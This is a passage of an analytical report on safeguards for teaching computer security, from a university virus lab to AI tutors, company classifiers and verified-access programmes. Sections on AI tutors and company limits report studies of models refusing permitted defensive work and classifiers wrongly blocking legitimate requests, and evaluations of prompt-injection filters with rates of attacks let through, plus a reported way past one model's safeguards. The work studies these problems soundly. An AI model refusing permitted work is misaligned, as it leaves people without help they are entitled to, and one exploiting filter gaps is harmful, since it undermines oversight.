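So even a perfect record could not have ruled out a rate of one student in forty.

A better study would assign places on an oversubscribed course by lottery and compare the later criminal records of applicants who got in and those who didn't. If one applicant in a thousand would commit a computer crime without taking the course, and the course doubled that risk, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Universities are therefore unlikely to get firm evidence on this soon, which is one reason they have relied on safeguards.

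### How universities limited the risk

*Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes the precautions for the first Calgary course. Aycock and Barker thought that technical barriers alone would fail, because nothing in a laboratory can stop a student from doing the work elsewhere.

Students spent about the first tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics before they could enter the laboratory. They had to sign an agreement that the university's lawyers wrote, and anyone who refused could transfer to another course. They worked in pairs on computers that would not start until both partners had logged in, so a student could not break the rules alone.

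The laboratory was a locked room with cameras and no outside network connection. Its rules, which Aycock and Barker adapted from those for biological hazards, also applied to the staff. Nobody could take a phone or a disk past a line of coloured tape on the floor. Every program had to contain a mechanism that stopped it from running outside the laboratory or after December 2003. After the course, technicians wiped the computers.

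Aycock also describes selecting students for the later spam and spyware course. Undergraduates needed good grades and had to write a page explaining why they wanted to take the course, and a committee assessed their explanations. The course took at most 16 people, and Aycock checked their identities at lectures. According to the University of Calgary's calendar, students still need the department's consent to take *Spam and Spyware*.

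Pike (2013), in *The “Ethics” of Teaching Ethical Hacking*, also looks for safeguards beyond ethics lessons. According to Happe and colleagues, this paper and a 2011 one by Jamil and Khan both propose codes of conduct, supervision and certificates that people must earn before going further.

It is hard to say which of these measures worked. Aycock and Barker wanted to measure the effect of the non-technical ones but had not done so. The isolated room protected well against an accidental escape, but it could not contain what the students had learned, which matters most when a tutor teaches more than its designer intended.

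### When the teacher is an AI

A university that gives an AI tutor to its own students can keep most of these safeguards. A tutor like SENSAI, which receives students' recent work, may even have more information about what they are doing than most lecturers could get. The safeguards are harder to keep when anyone can sign up for the tutor.

| Safeguard at Calgary | With an AI tutor open to strangers |
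|---|---|
| Selection by grades, essay and committee | Mostly lost, since the tutor knows only what users tell it |
| Signed legal agreement | Users can accept terms, but a false name makes them hard to enforce |
| Law and ethics lessons first | Possible, though a user can give the expected answers and move on |
| Supervision by staff and a partner | The company can review conversations but not what users do elsewhere |
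| Isolated laboratory | Possible for the exercises, but users have their own computers too |

Some AI companies now check users' identities, which could restore part of the selection. These checks would establish who a user is, but an essay and an interview might also reveal something about why she wants to learn.

Security workers used to learn their skills over years of education and work, alongside colleagues who showed them what was acceptable. Someone who gets an AI to do the difficult parts can skip those years and the ethical training that came with them. Happe and colleagues call this loss a "capability-ethics gap". It applies most clearly to AI agents. A tutor that makes its students work for each skill takes longer, so it has more chances to teach the rules too.

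A lecturer can also respond to signs of trouble. Every semester, a few of Farnell's students ask him how to get into a lover's phone, and he turns the class into a discussion of relationships. An AI tutor could respond similarly. But Farnell will see the student again the next week, whereas a stranger who dislikes the tutor's answer can open another account or use a different system.

Happe and colleagues also point out that requiring a person to approve each step an agent takes prevents accidents by well-meaning users but doesn't stop an attacker, who will approve the attack. A public tutor that relies on its students to supervise themselves has the same weakness.

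If one student in a thousand had bad intentions, a class of 16 would include such a person less than 2% of the time, while an AI tutor with 100,000 users would have about a hundred. Many of them could learn the same things elsewhere, but Calgary's method of reading every application would be of little use to a company with that many users.

### Intent, content and recipient in law

The law can restrict teaching because of what the teacher intends, what she teaches or whom she teaches. A federal explosives statute, section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, depends mainly on intent. Under it, a teacher commits a crime if she teaches someone to make or use a bomb and either intends the lesson to further a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular learner plans to use it that way. A lecturer who explains the same chemistry without that intent or knowledge does not break this law.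 The statute doesn't cover hacking, but a teacher who deliberately helps a student break into someone's computer could be guilty as an accomplice.

The US Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* shows how much it can matter who is being taught. Federal law forbids giving "material support" to foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist organisations. Support includes training, which the law defines as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge. The plaintiffs wanted, among other things, to teach members of the PKK, a designated Kurdish group, to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully.

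The court ruled six to three that the government could forbid this. The majority reasoned that a terrorist group could misuse even peaceful skills. A teacher can break the law without intending to further terrorism, as long as she knows that the group is on the list or engages in terrorism. A company that doesn't know who its users are would usually lack that knowledge, although American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

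Export rules depend on what is shared and where it goes. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States. But the regulations exclude information and software released through an academic institution's catalogue courses or their teaching laboratories, so a university's security course can admit foreign students without a licence for ordinary teaching. The regulations also generally exclude published information. A company's public AI tutor is not a catalogue course, so it would need to rely on another exclusion.

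Governments have struggled to write such rules for hacking tools. Happe and colleagues recount that in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export agreement, added software for breaking into computers to its list. Researchers objected that this would make it harder to share security weaknesses across borders so that others could fix them. The United States declined to adopt the rule as written, and governments later narrowed it.

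Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply an "article" in the belief that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime, even if the supplier wishes no harm. An article can be any program or data in electronic form, so a lecturer takes a greater legal risk by handing out a tool than by explaining how it works. *Pedagogic Challenges in Teaching Cyber Security* calls it an ethical conundrum that making such a tool for students may be illegal. A lecturer who gives one to a dozen students she has selected, for use in a closed laboratory, has good grounds to believe that they will use it lawfully, and much better grounds than a company whose tutor writes the same program for any stranger who asks.

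## Limits built into a tutoring system

The designer of a public AI tutor can't interview everyone who signs up, but can decide what instructions the model gets, what material it draws on, how much help it gives and where students practise. Designers mostly adopted these limits to stop students from copying answers or to protect children from unsuitable content. Few were considering students who learn too much, so a limit can serve its original purpose well without addressing that problem.

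### Role instructions

Many tutors, including SENSAI, rely on written instructions to behave like a patient teacher. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT setting that asks guiding questions and gives hints instead of finished answers. OpenAI used written instructions rather than retraining the model because it could improve them quickly, and accepted some inconsistent behaviour between conversations. Students can also turn study mode off mid-conversation, so it limits only those who choose to keep it on.

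Instructions can also conflict. In *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, Pisan (2026) describes a tutor for two university data structures courses and argues that instructions alone are not enough. A model that has to be warm, accurate and encouraging without ever revealing the solution may fail to meet one of these requirements when a frustrated student presses it.

*EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested several tutors on 600 programming questions. When course policy limited how much help a tutor could give, two small models with strict instructions gave away too much 22.7% and 25.4% of the time. A current model would probably do better.

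### Answers tied to a curriculum

A designer can also have the system look up passages in approved course materials and tell the model to base its answer on them. In Hossain and colleagues' test, this reduced unsupported claims but not leaks. One of the small models gave away too much 31.2% of the time with course materials, compared with 25.4% with strict instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. The materials contained much of what a student needed to finish an exercise. When someone asked for the complete code for a lab assignment, the tutor assembled most of it from the lab's instructions.

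EduGuard, the researchers' full system, also decides what kind of help to give and checks the reply before the student sees it. It gave away too much 9.8% of the time. Removing the part that chooses the kind of help raised the rate to 27.0%, a bigger increase than removing any other part caused. Leaks apparently depended more on how much help the tutor gave than on where its information came from.

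CyberAGENTS, a security tutor developed mainly at Arizona State University, draws its challenges from a map of what students should learn. *Cyberagents* (Hornung, Marasinghe Arachchige and colleagues, 2026) describes how software extracts tools, attacks, weaknesses and defences from the course materials, gives each a difficulty level and records which ones students need to learn first. The system checks each challenge, hint or assessment against safety rules and an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in the field and how they can relate, before showing it to the student. If the text fails, the model generates it again.

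The map is closer to a written boundary than SENSAI's instructions are. But it lists what to teach, not what students should be unable to do afterwards, and an accurate explanation of how an attack exploits a weakness may well pass the checks. Even a tutor that teaches only the topics on its map can prepare a student for the next topic, as knowledge space theory predicts.

Hornung and colleagues had 24 undergraduates use the system for 5 to 15 minutes each. A language model graded the transcripts and scored the challenges 4.20 out of 5, against 3.46 for a version without the map and the ontology. The comparison is rough because only 26 transcripts came from that version. The researchers did not test what students could do afterwards, either with material in the map or with material outside it.

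### Hints in place of solutions

Pisan's tutor sorts help into eight levels. The lowest is encouragement with no new content, the middle ones include a leading question about the next step, and the highest is the full solution. Before each reply, an ordinary program sets the highest level the model may use. The program uses records of what the student has mastered and never reads her messages, so nothing she writes to the tutor can persuade it to raise the limit. Students who know less get more help, and only an instructor can unlock full solutions. Other software removes solution code from replies, and a second model checks the risky ones.

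Pisan tested the tutor with scripted students, some of whom tried to make it ignore its instructions. In the first run, replies stayed within the limit about 77% of the time, and the second model wanted changes to 43% of the replies to honest students. After several rounds of fixes, the figures were 100% and 0%. But each run had only about two dozen turns. A tutor that broke its limit on one turn in ten would still get through 24 turns without a failure about 8% of the time:

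0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08.

Pisan also designed the fixes around the failures that these scripted students exposed, so the tutor would probably do worse with real ones.

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out safety standards for products used in England's schools and colleges. The department expects tutors to start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It also expects some friction, or a teacher's approval, before a pupil can switch to a mode that gives full answers more readily. It wants to prevent pupils from losing skills by letting the AI think for them.

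Hints are meant to make pupils learn more. A tutor that gives hints doesn't hand a finished attack to a security student who couldn't have produced one, but the learning trials suggest that she will understand more and may get further with the next topic. If a tutor withholds too much, students may switch to an unrestricted chatbot, which is why Pisan counts excessive blocking as a failure.

### Screening questions and answers

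Some systems check the student's question before it reaches the model, the model's answer before it reaches the student, or both. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, describe a system for school pupils in which a classifier estimates the probability that a question is harmful. The system blocks questions above 0.92 and passes on those at 0.04 or below. For questions in between, it adds instructions on how to respond safely, because pupils often ask alarming questions out of curiosity. Another classifier then checks the answer in sections and stops it if any section looks harmful. Fei and colleagues accept that their system is stricter about some mature topics than a general filter would be.

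Screening questions by topic is harder in security courses, because a question about how an attack works may come from the assigned reading. A topic filter has to either allow most such questions or block much of the syllabus.

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compared defences for a programming tutor using 480 invented queries: 369 attempts to make the tutor ignore its instructions and 111 ordinary questions.

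| Defence | Attempts let through | Ordinary questions wrongly blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | None |
| Word patterns only | 69.7% | 0% | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Maiorano's layered system | 46.3% | 0% | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 milliseconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, which consults a language model | 0% | 16.2% | 1.5 seconds |

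Blocking 16.2% of ordinary questions would be a serious nuisance. SENSAI's 309 students sent an average of 461 queries each over a semester. If nearly all of these were legitimate, such a filter would wrongly block the average student more than 70 times. NeMo Guardrails also took more than 4.7 seconds on about one query in twenty.

The trade-off is less severe than it looks in the table. On a more permissive setting, NeMo Guardrails let through only 2.4% of the attempts and blocked no ordinary questions, although Maiorano reports about 0.2 seconds of extra delay and a charge for each query. A less sensitive setting of Prompt Guard also blocked no ordinary questions and let through 40.7% of the attempts, fewer than Maiorano's own system did. With the right settings, a school would mainly have to weigh protection against speed and cost. These settings might do worse on new queries, though,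 and even a filter that blocks none of 111 ordinary questions could wrongly block up to about 2.7% of them in wider use.

An attempt that gets past the filter may still fail. Maiorano sent the 171 attempts that the layered system had missed to a GPT-4.1 tutor with teaching instructions. The model provider's own filter blocked 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. The automatic check of the tutor's replies may have missed partial leaks.

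The test also provides little evidence about the leaks in SENSAI's records. Most of those leaks came in reply to ordinary requests for help, which a filter on questions should let through, so only a check on the answers could have caught them.

### Human review

Oak National Academy, a public body that provides teaching materials in England, combined several limits in Aila, a tool that helps teachers plan lessons for pupils aged 5 to 16. Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools*, describe its four guardrails:

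- instructions on what suits the pupils' age and the national curriculum
- a filter that stops attempts to make Aila ignore its instructions
- a separate model that checks each section of a lesson without seeing the instructions or the teacher's request
- a teacher who reviews the lesson before pupils see it

The teacher's wording can't influence the separate model, but the model also lacks context, and Oak deliberately made it oversensitive. It might block a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" because of the title, even though the finished lesson would have discussed the ethics of such weapons in a way suitable for 15- and 16-year-olds. Clark and colleagues give no figures for how often such mistakes happen.

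A teacher who knows her class can correct problems that the automatic checks miss. But when an AI tutor replies to students directly, there usually isn't time for someone to read each reply first. Human tutors did approve every message in the British trial of LearnLM, but doing that for thousands of users would require a very large staff.

Companies can instead review conversations afterwards, using software to choose which ones people read. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, uses language models to look for problems such as unsafe content and replies that give away too much. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that these models recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model confirmed 6% of them. On a set of test cases, 24 of 4,002 flags marked real problems, so a reviewer would have had to read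 about 167 flags to find one.

MagicSchool then told the models to flag only clear failures and, for many of the checks, required several runs to agree. After that, 43 of 88 flags on the test cases were correct. The new set-up caught all 570 invented examples of serious failures, but the company had deliberately made these obvious. A reply that taught a student slightly too much would be harder to spot. Many of the checks were also applied to a single reply without the earlier conversation, so they could not detect what a student had pieced together from several replies.

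### Practice on isolated systems

*Detecting Unsuccessful Students in Cybersecurity Exercises in Two Different Learning Environments* (2024) describes exercises on simulated machines where students who get stuck on a task can display its solution. If the practice system isn't connected to outside networks, a student's mistakes can't damage anyone else's computers. Isolation would also contain an AI agent that strayed outside the permitted area, as one did in Yu and colleagues' penetration-testing trial.

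But isolation doesn't limit what students take away, as with Calgary's locked laboratory, and trainers want practice to carry over to real work. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes training for shipping staff on a practice network that got harder as they progressed. The evaluation measured how much they retained and how well they could respond to incidents. An attack course that did equally well on such measures would leave its students better able to attack real systems.

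### What a learner accumulates over weeks

Most of these limits apply to a single question, answer or exercise. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that acceptable individual answers do not show that sustained use is safe. The paper is about flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy, but its argument also applies to a student who learns one permitted thing at a time. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) proposes scoring a whole conversation instead of each message. This would still miss what a student learns across separate weekly conversations.

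Some tutors follow students for longer. Pisan's tutor tracks mastery of 136 linked goals and uses the results to decide how much help to give and when a student can move on. Under the English standards, products should report how long each pupil uses them and how often pupils ask the AI to do their thinking. Neither approach estimates skills the tutor did not teach.

The closest published case is PACE, a system for training emergency call-takers in Nashville. Chen, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *PACE*, describe how it estimates each trainee's mastery of about a thousand skills in a programme that typically lasts six to eight weeks. When a trainee demonstrates one skill, PACE also adjusts its estimates for similar skills that it has not observed:

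new estimate = [current estimate + (similarity × mastery of the observed skill)] / 2

Suppose PACE estimates a trainee's mastery of an unobserved skill at 0.20, her mastery of an observed skill is 0.90, and the similarity between the two skills is 0.8. The new estimate for the unobserved skill is (0.20 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.46, more than double the old one, although she has not attempted that skill. The similarity depends largely on how alike the written descriptions of the two skills are, which may be a poor guide to what people can do. The formula can even lower an estimate after a good performance. If the old estimate had been 0.90, the new one would have been 0.81.

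Chen and colleagues built PACE to find gaps in trainees' skills and fill them. They tested it largely on simulated trainees, whose true mastery they could set in advance. The 2024 study of security exercises likewise analysed students' activity to find those who were failing. No published tutor seems to be designed to detect when a student has gained a skill that the course was meant to leave out.

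### Privacy and fairness

Such a tutor would need a detailed record of each student. Li and colleagues warn that details people share for separate tasks can reveal more when combined. A record suggesting that a named student could probably break into a company's systems might interest employers or the police, even if she had never thought of doing so.

The Department for Education already expects products to log pupils' questions and the replies, but mainly for the pupils' own protection. It wants companies to keep data collected for monitoring and safeguarding to a minimum and not use it for anything else. Tracking students to protect other people from them would be harder to justify. According to the department's standards, data protection law also requires companies to tell people about automated profiling and the logic behind it, but if companies explained which forbidden skill they were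 tracking, students would learn what to look up.

Mistaken flags would affect students who had done nothing wrong. Suppose 5% of a class of 720 have gained an unintended skill, and the tutor flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. It would flag about 29 students who have the skill and 68 who don't, so 70% of the flags would be wrong. Many of the students flagged correctly would simply have learned quickly or studied the subject elsewhere.

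The mistakes might also affect some students more than others. In Maiorano's test, NeMo Guardrails blocked 6 of 21 ordinary questions from simulated curious beginners but only 1 of 22 from simulated security testers. Chance could explain much of that difference, since the groups were so small. Maiorano's own system let through 25.1% of attempts in English and 73.5% in Portuguese, so students in the same course could face stricter or looser limits depending on their language.

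### Which limits address which route

The limits differ in which of three problems they can affect: a tutor that gives away too much, a student who combines permitted lessons, and a student who misuses what the course meant to teach.

| Limit | Tutor gives away too much | Student combines permitted lessons | Student misuses a taught skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions | Helps, but unreliable | Little effect | Little effect |
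| Fixed curriculum | Restricts topics, not the amount of help | May stop the tutor from teaching the next topic, but not the student from working it out | No effect |
| Hints | Helps against finished solutions | May make it more likely | No effect |
| Screening | Helps, especially on answers | Little effect | Helps only if she reveals her plans |
| Human review | Helps, but often too late | Possible if a teacher knows the student well | Possible if someone notices a warning sign |
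| Isolated practice | No effect | No effect | Prevents harm during exercises, not afterwards |

Using several limits together should reduce leaks, because a mistake has to get past all of them. It helps much less with a student who combines permitted lessons, since each lesson would pass every check.

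## Limits set by AI companies: refusals, filters and verified access

A tutor built on a commercial model is also subject to the limits set by the model's maker, most of which the tutor's designer can't remove. AI companies set these limits to prevent attacks, with little thought for teaching, so they can block material on the tutor's syllabus as easily as material beyond it.

### The layers beneath a tutor

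Companies train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of stealing credentials. A trained refusal is one of the model's possible replies, so whether the model refuses can depend on how a request is worded.

Classifiers check the request, the answer or both, and can block them regardless of how the model itself would respond. In Anthropic's apps, a request that a classifier blocks on the Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 model usually goes to an older model instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that developers who build their own products on these models must set up this fallback themselves. If a tutor's developer forgot to do so, a student whose request was blocked would get no answer.

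Anthropic's classifiers also check all of the model's input, including files. This could be a problem for a tutor like SENSAI, which receives the student's recent work. If that work included a half-finished attack on a practice system, a classifier might block a harmless question about an error message.

Companies also monitor accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn users it suspects of breaking the rules, and to slow or end their access. A block does not by itself mean that someone has broken the rules. Monitoring may work less well when students use an AI tutor, because hundreds of them can share one developer's account.

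Verified access, the newest layer, places fewer restrictions on users who have proved who they are and what work they do. Companies added it largely because the other layers block so much legitimate security work.

### The safety margin

A classifier typically scores how harmful each request looks, and the company blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 20 are harmful.

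| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12 | 8 | 50 of 9,980 (0.5%) |
| Strict | 19 | 1 | 998 of 9,980 (10%) |

The strict threshold blocks seven more harmful requests and 948 more legitimate ones, or about 135 legitimate ones for each extra harmful request. Only 19 of the 1,017 requests it blocks (about 2%) are harmful, so a company would be wrong to treat a blocked user as a likely criminal.

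Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that further increased the number of harmless requests flagged during routine coding.

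The value of the strict threshold depends on what the seven extra requests could lead to. If one of them would have helped someone shut down a hospital's computers, 948 interruptions are easily justified, but they achieve very little if that person could have got the same help from another company's model.

The interruptions also affect some users more than others. Suppose 1,000 of the legitimate requests concern security and account for 900 of the 998 wrongful blocks. Then 90% of legitimate security requests would be blocked, compared with about 1% of other legitimate requests.

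An average over all users is a poor guide to a security student's experience. The Hacker News (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that fallback occurs in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure covers every subject and includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate, although a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief called it one. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity tasks.

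### Anthropic's categories and tiers

For Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic divides security work into four categories:

- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. They include ransomware, writing malware and moving stolen data.
- High-risk dual uses are part of a security professional's normal work but could do serious harm. They include penetration testing and developing exploits, which are ways of taking advantage of a weakness.
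- Low-risk dual uses are mostly defensive, such as finding weaknesses that other tools can already find. Anthropic still blocks many of these requests as part of the safety margin.
- Benign uses include secure coding, fixing known weaknesses, and "certifications and education".

Taking malware apart counts as benign and writing it is prohibited, which is close to the line antivirus professionals wanted at Calgary in 2003. A student in Ford and Allen's course could get help with much of the work, but a student in Aycock's or Ledin's could not get help with the main assignment.

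High-risk dual uses are harder to judge because a hired tester and an intruder may send the same request. A classifier can't reliably tell from the request who is asking or whether the system's owner has given permission. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, verified users of those models can apply to have blocks on high-risk dual uses lifted, but not blocks on prohibited uses.

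Since October 2026, verification has had three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking reported weaknesses | Individuals and organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 people |
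| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people |

No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline, or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Individual applicants need a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access takes longer and requires evidence of expertise, such as professional certificates or public research. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

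Unverified users can still use the general models to review code for security, work out how someone might attack a system, fix known weaknesses and look for new ones in their own code. But Anthropic warns in an October version of its page that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, even though it is listed as benign on the Fable 5 list.

### OpenAI's scheme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce interruptions, while security teams could ask to join an invitation-only programme with more permissive models.

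In April, OpenAI extended the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced extra tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. The model went first to vetted companies, organisations and researchers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the identity check used a photo of a government ID, which an outside firm, Persona, processed.

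The scheme is now part of a larger security programme called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds authorised penetration testing and specialised security models. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

OpenAI says its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards even for Blue users. A verified individual therefore has to choose between the newest models and one that refuses less.

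OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models completed requests for advanced attack work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Verifying as an individual to get Blue access therefore made almost no difference for these requests. The test does not show how much Blue helps with the defensive work it is meant for.

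### Whether learners can qualify

Anthropic describes Defense Access as suitable for security staff, maintainers of free software, independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, but doesn't list students. A self-taught beginner who already reports vulnerabilities to companies can describe that work in an application, while one who has only read a textbook has very little to describe.

In April, OpenAI listed "security education" among the activities that verified users could continue. The current descriptions of Blue and Red focus on professional work and do not mention it. An adult student can still apply for Blue as an individual, but OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a small device for signing in. OpenAI also rejects anyone under 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region.

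The age rule excludes school pupils who enter security competitions. It would also have excluded the 15-year-old whom Tokyo police arrested over the attack on an anime service, but it would not have stopped him from using ChatGPT, as he allegedly did.

Teachers can apply as individuals, and Anthropic lets universities apply as organisations. Defense Access has no default limit on the number of users, so a university could in principle cover a whole class. But Anthropic intends it for people who regularly do security work and does not say whether coursework counts. Red Team Access is impractical for a large course like SENSAI's because it covers at most 75 members of a named team and requires the organisation to run background checks.

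A tutor offered to the public must run with the standard safeguards, even if its developer has passed every check. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, a category that includes any conversational tutor. OpenAI forbids members to extend Daybreak to customers or other outside users.

Those safeguards still allow a lot of teaching. Anthropic counts questions about past weaknesses and widely taught security practices as benign. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, the classifiers blocked none of 15 multiple-choice questions on computer security but all 15 on high-school biology.

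With only 15 questions, the true rate for security could be as high as about 18%, since 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05. Companies also adjust their classifiers, so the result may not hold for later versions. A multiple-choice question is also much easier to recognise as schoolwork than a request for help with a half-written program.

Students are therefore most likely to have trouble with practical exercises. In a CTF, a student has to break into a system, which looks like high-risk dual use but is also education, which Anthropic calls benign. Anthropic's list of categories does not mention such exercises. Students on SENSAI's course found the tutor least useful for the harder challenges. A newer model with strict classifiers might be better at those challenges but unable to discuss them.

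A block that stops the model from finishing an exercise can also act like a tutor's rule against giving answers, though the student gets no hint. The companies allow explanations more readily than finished attacks, and if the learning trials are a good guide, explanations are also what leave people with lasting skills. So the standard safeguards probably limit what a student can do with the AI more than what she can learn from it.

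### Evidence of wrongly blocked work

The best study of the problem, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,390 requests to AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams protect working systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all of them came from a permitted defensive exercise.

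| Model | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model | 6.6% |

The models most often refused requests to help make systems harder to attack (43.8%) and to analyse malware (34.3%). They never refused requests to analyse logs, the records a system keeps of its activity. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

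The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. A further comparison using the same tasks suggested that the statement itself was part of the reason, although students may also have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive. Campbell and colleagues think the models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them.

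The study's most striking figure is that the models refused 50% of requests that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of permission. It is also the least reliable figure, because the published percentages imply that only about ten requests had both.

The overall refusal rate of 12.2% may also overstate how often students went without help. Campbell and colleagues used a program that searched replies for phrases typical of refusals, and they counted vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals. The tested models date from 2024, so the rates can't be applied to current models, which have different training and additional classifiers.

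In RAND's security trial, which used 2025 models, about half of the participants with AI had a request refused. They were attempting attacks, so the companies may have intended some of those refusals.

Evidence about newer models comes mainly from individuals. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said Fable refused even to read a blog post. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, told CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine defensive tasks to an older model. People who run into blocks are more likely to complain than people who don't, so these accounts show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

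Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) nevertheless describes high refusal rates as common for defenders, and both companies acknowledge that they block legitimate work. None of this evidence shows how often current models block beginners following a course.

### What an identity check can establish

An obvious objection to verified access is that checking someone's passport doesn't reveal what they plan to do. For example, a student attacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report was interviewing for a security job and could have described a plausible professional use.

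OpenAI accepts part of this objection. Its *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and the company combines them with other safeguards. A company that knows who a user is can link suspicious activity to her and make it harder for her to return under a new name. Someone with a career to lose may also behave more carefully when the company knows her name.

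In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) compares the checks to those of banks, which verify customers' identities, learn their normal activity and examine risky customers more closely. Helton, who works in security, applied to Anthropic's programme in April 2026 after Claude Code blocked a question about settings in a common programming tool. Anthropic approved him within days, but he thought the check "wasn't exactly robust". Anthropic introduced the three tiers after this, so the current checks may be stricter.

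The comparison with banks suggests that identity checks are useful mainly when someone also watches what happens afterwards. A verified claim of permission is at least better than a typed one, which anyone can make and which seems to have counted against the students in the defence competition. Calgary's applicants had to prove who they were and explain why they wanted the course, but their answers could not show what they would want years later.

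### Whether verification favours established professionals

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A large security firm can easily produce a certificate, an accreditation or a published finding, but a newcomer may need the tools to earn one. If employers come to expect experience with the restricted models, access controls could also make it harder to enter the profession.

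OpenAI has replied that it wants clear, objective criteria and automated checks, so that its staff do not choose arbitrarily between legitimate users. It does not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic has a separate route to Red Team Access for small testing firms, which must have a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

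These measures help small firms more than learners. Objective criteria still favour people who already have credentials, and OpenAI reserves the loosest safeguards on its newest models for organisations. This probably disadvantages beginners only modestly, because they need explanations and practice more than a model that can develop a new exploit. It disadvantages advanced students and independent researchers more, because their work is more like that of professionals.

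An access tier for accredited courses could reduce the unfairness. It could permit attacks on practice systems that the university registers in advance, and make the teacher responsible for the students' access. A classifier would then have some evidence of permission that did not depend on the student's word, and students would not need to pass as professionals.

### Models that anyone can download

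All these layers except trained refusals work only if the company runs the model itself. When someone downloads a model and runs it on her own computer, the maker can't check her identity, read her conversations or suspend her account. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used one such model, Kimi K3, to find new weaknesses in real software.

Less capable models can sometimes do the work that companies block on restricted ones. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that several, including Kimi K2.7 and some of its own older models, could identify the same weaknesses as Fable 5. Blocking that work on Fable 5 inconvenienced its users without stopping anyone willing to switch models.

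The companies can reply that a delay is still useful, because defenders can find and repair weaknesses before downloadable models catch up. In February 2026, OpenAI gave a similar reason for starting its scheme, saying it expected many capable models to become widely available soon. The value of the delay depends on whether defenders use it. The attacker AWS studied relied on basic faults that the devices' owners could have fixed beforehand.

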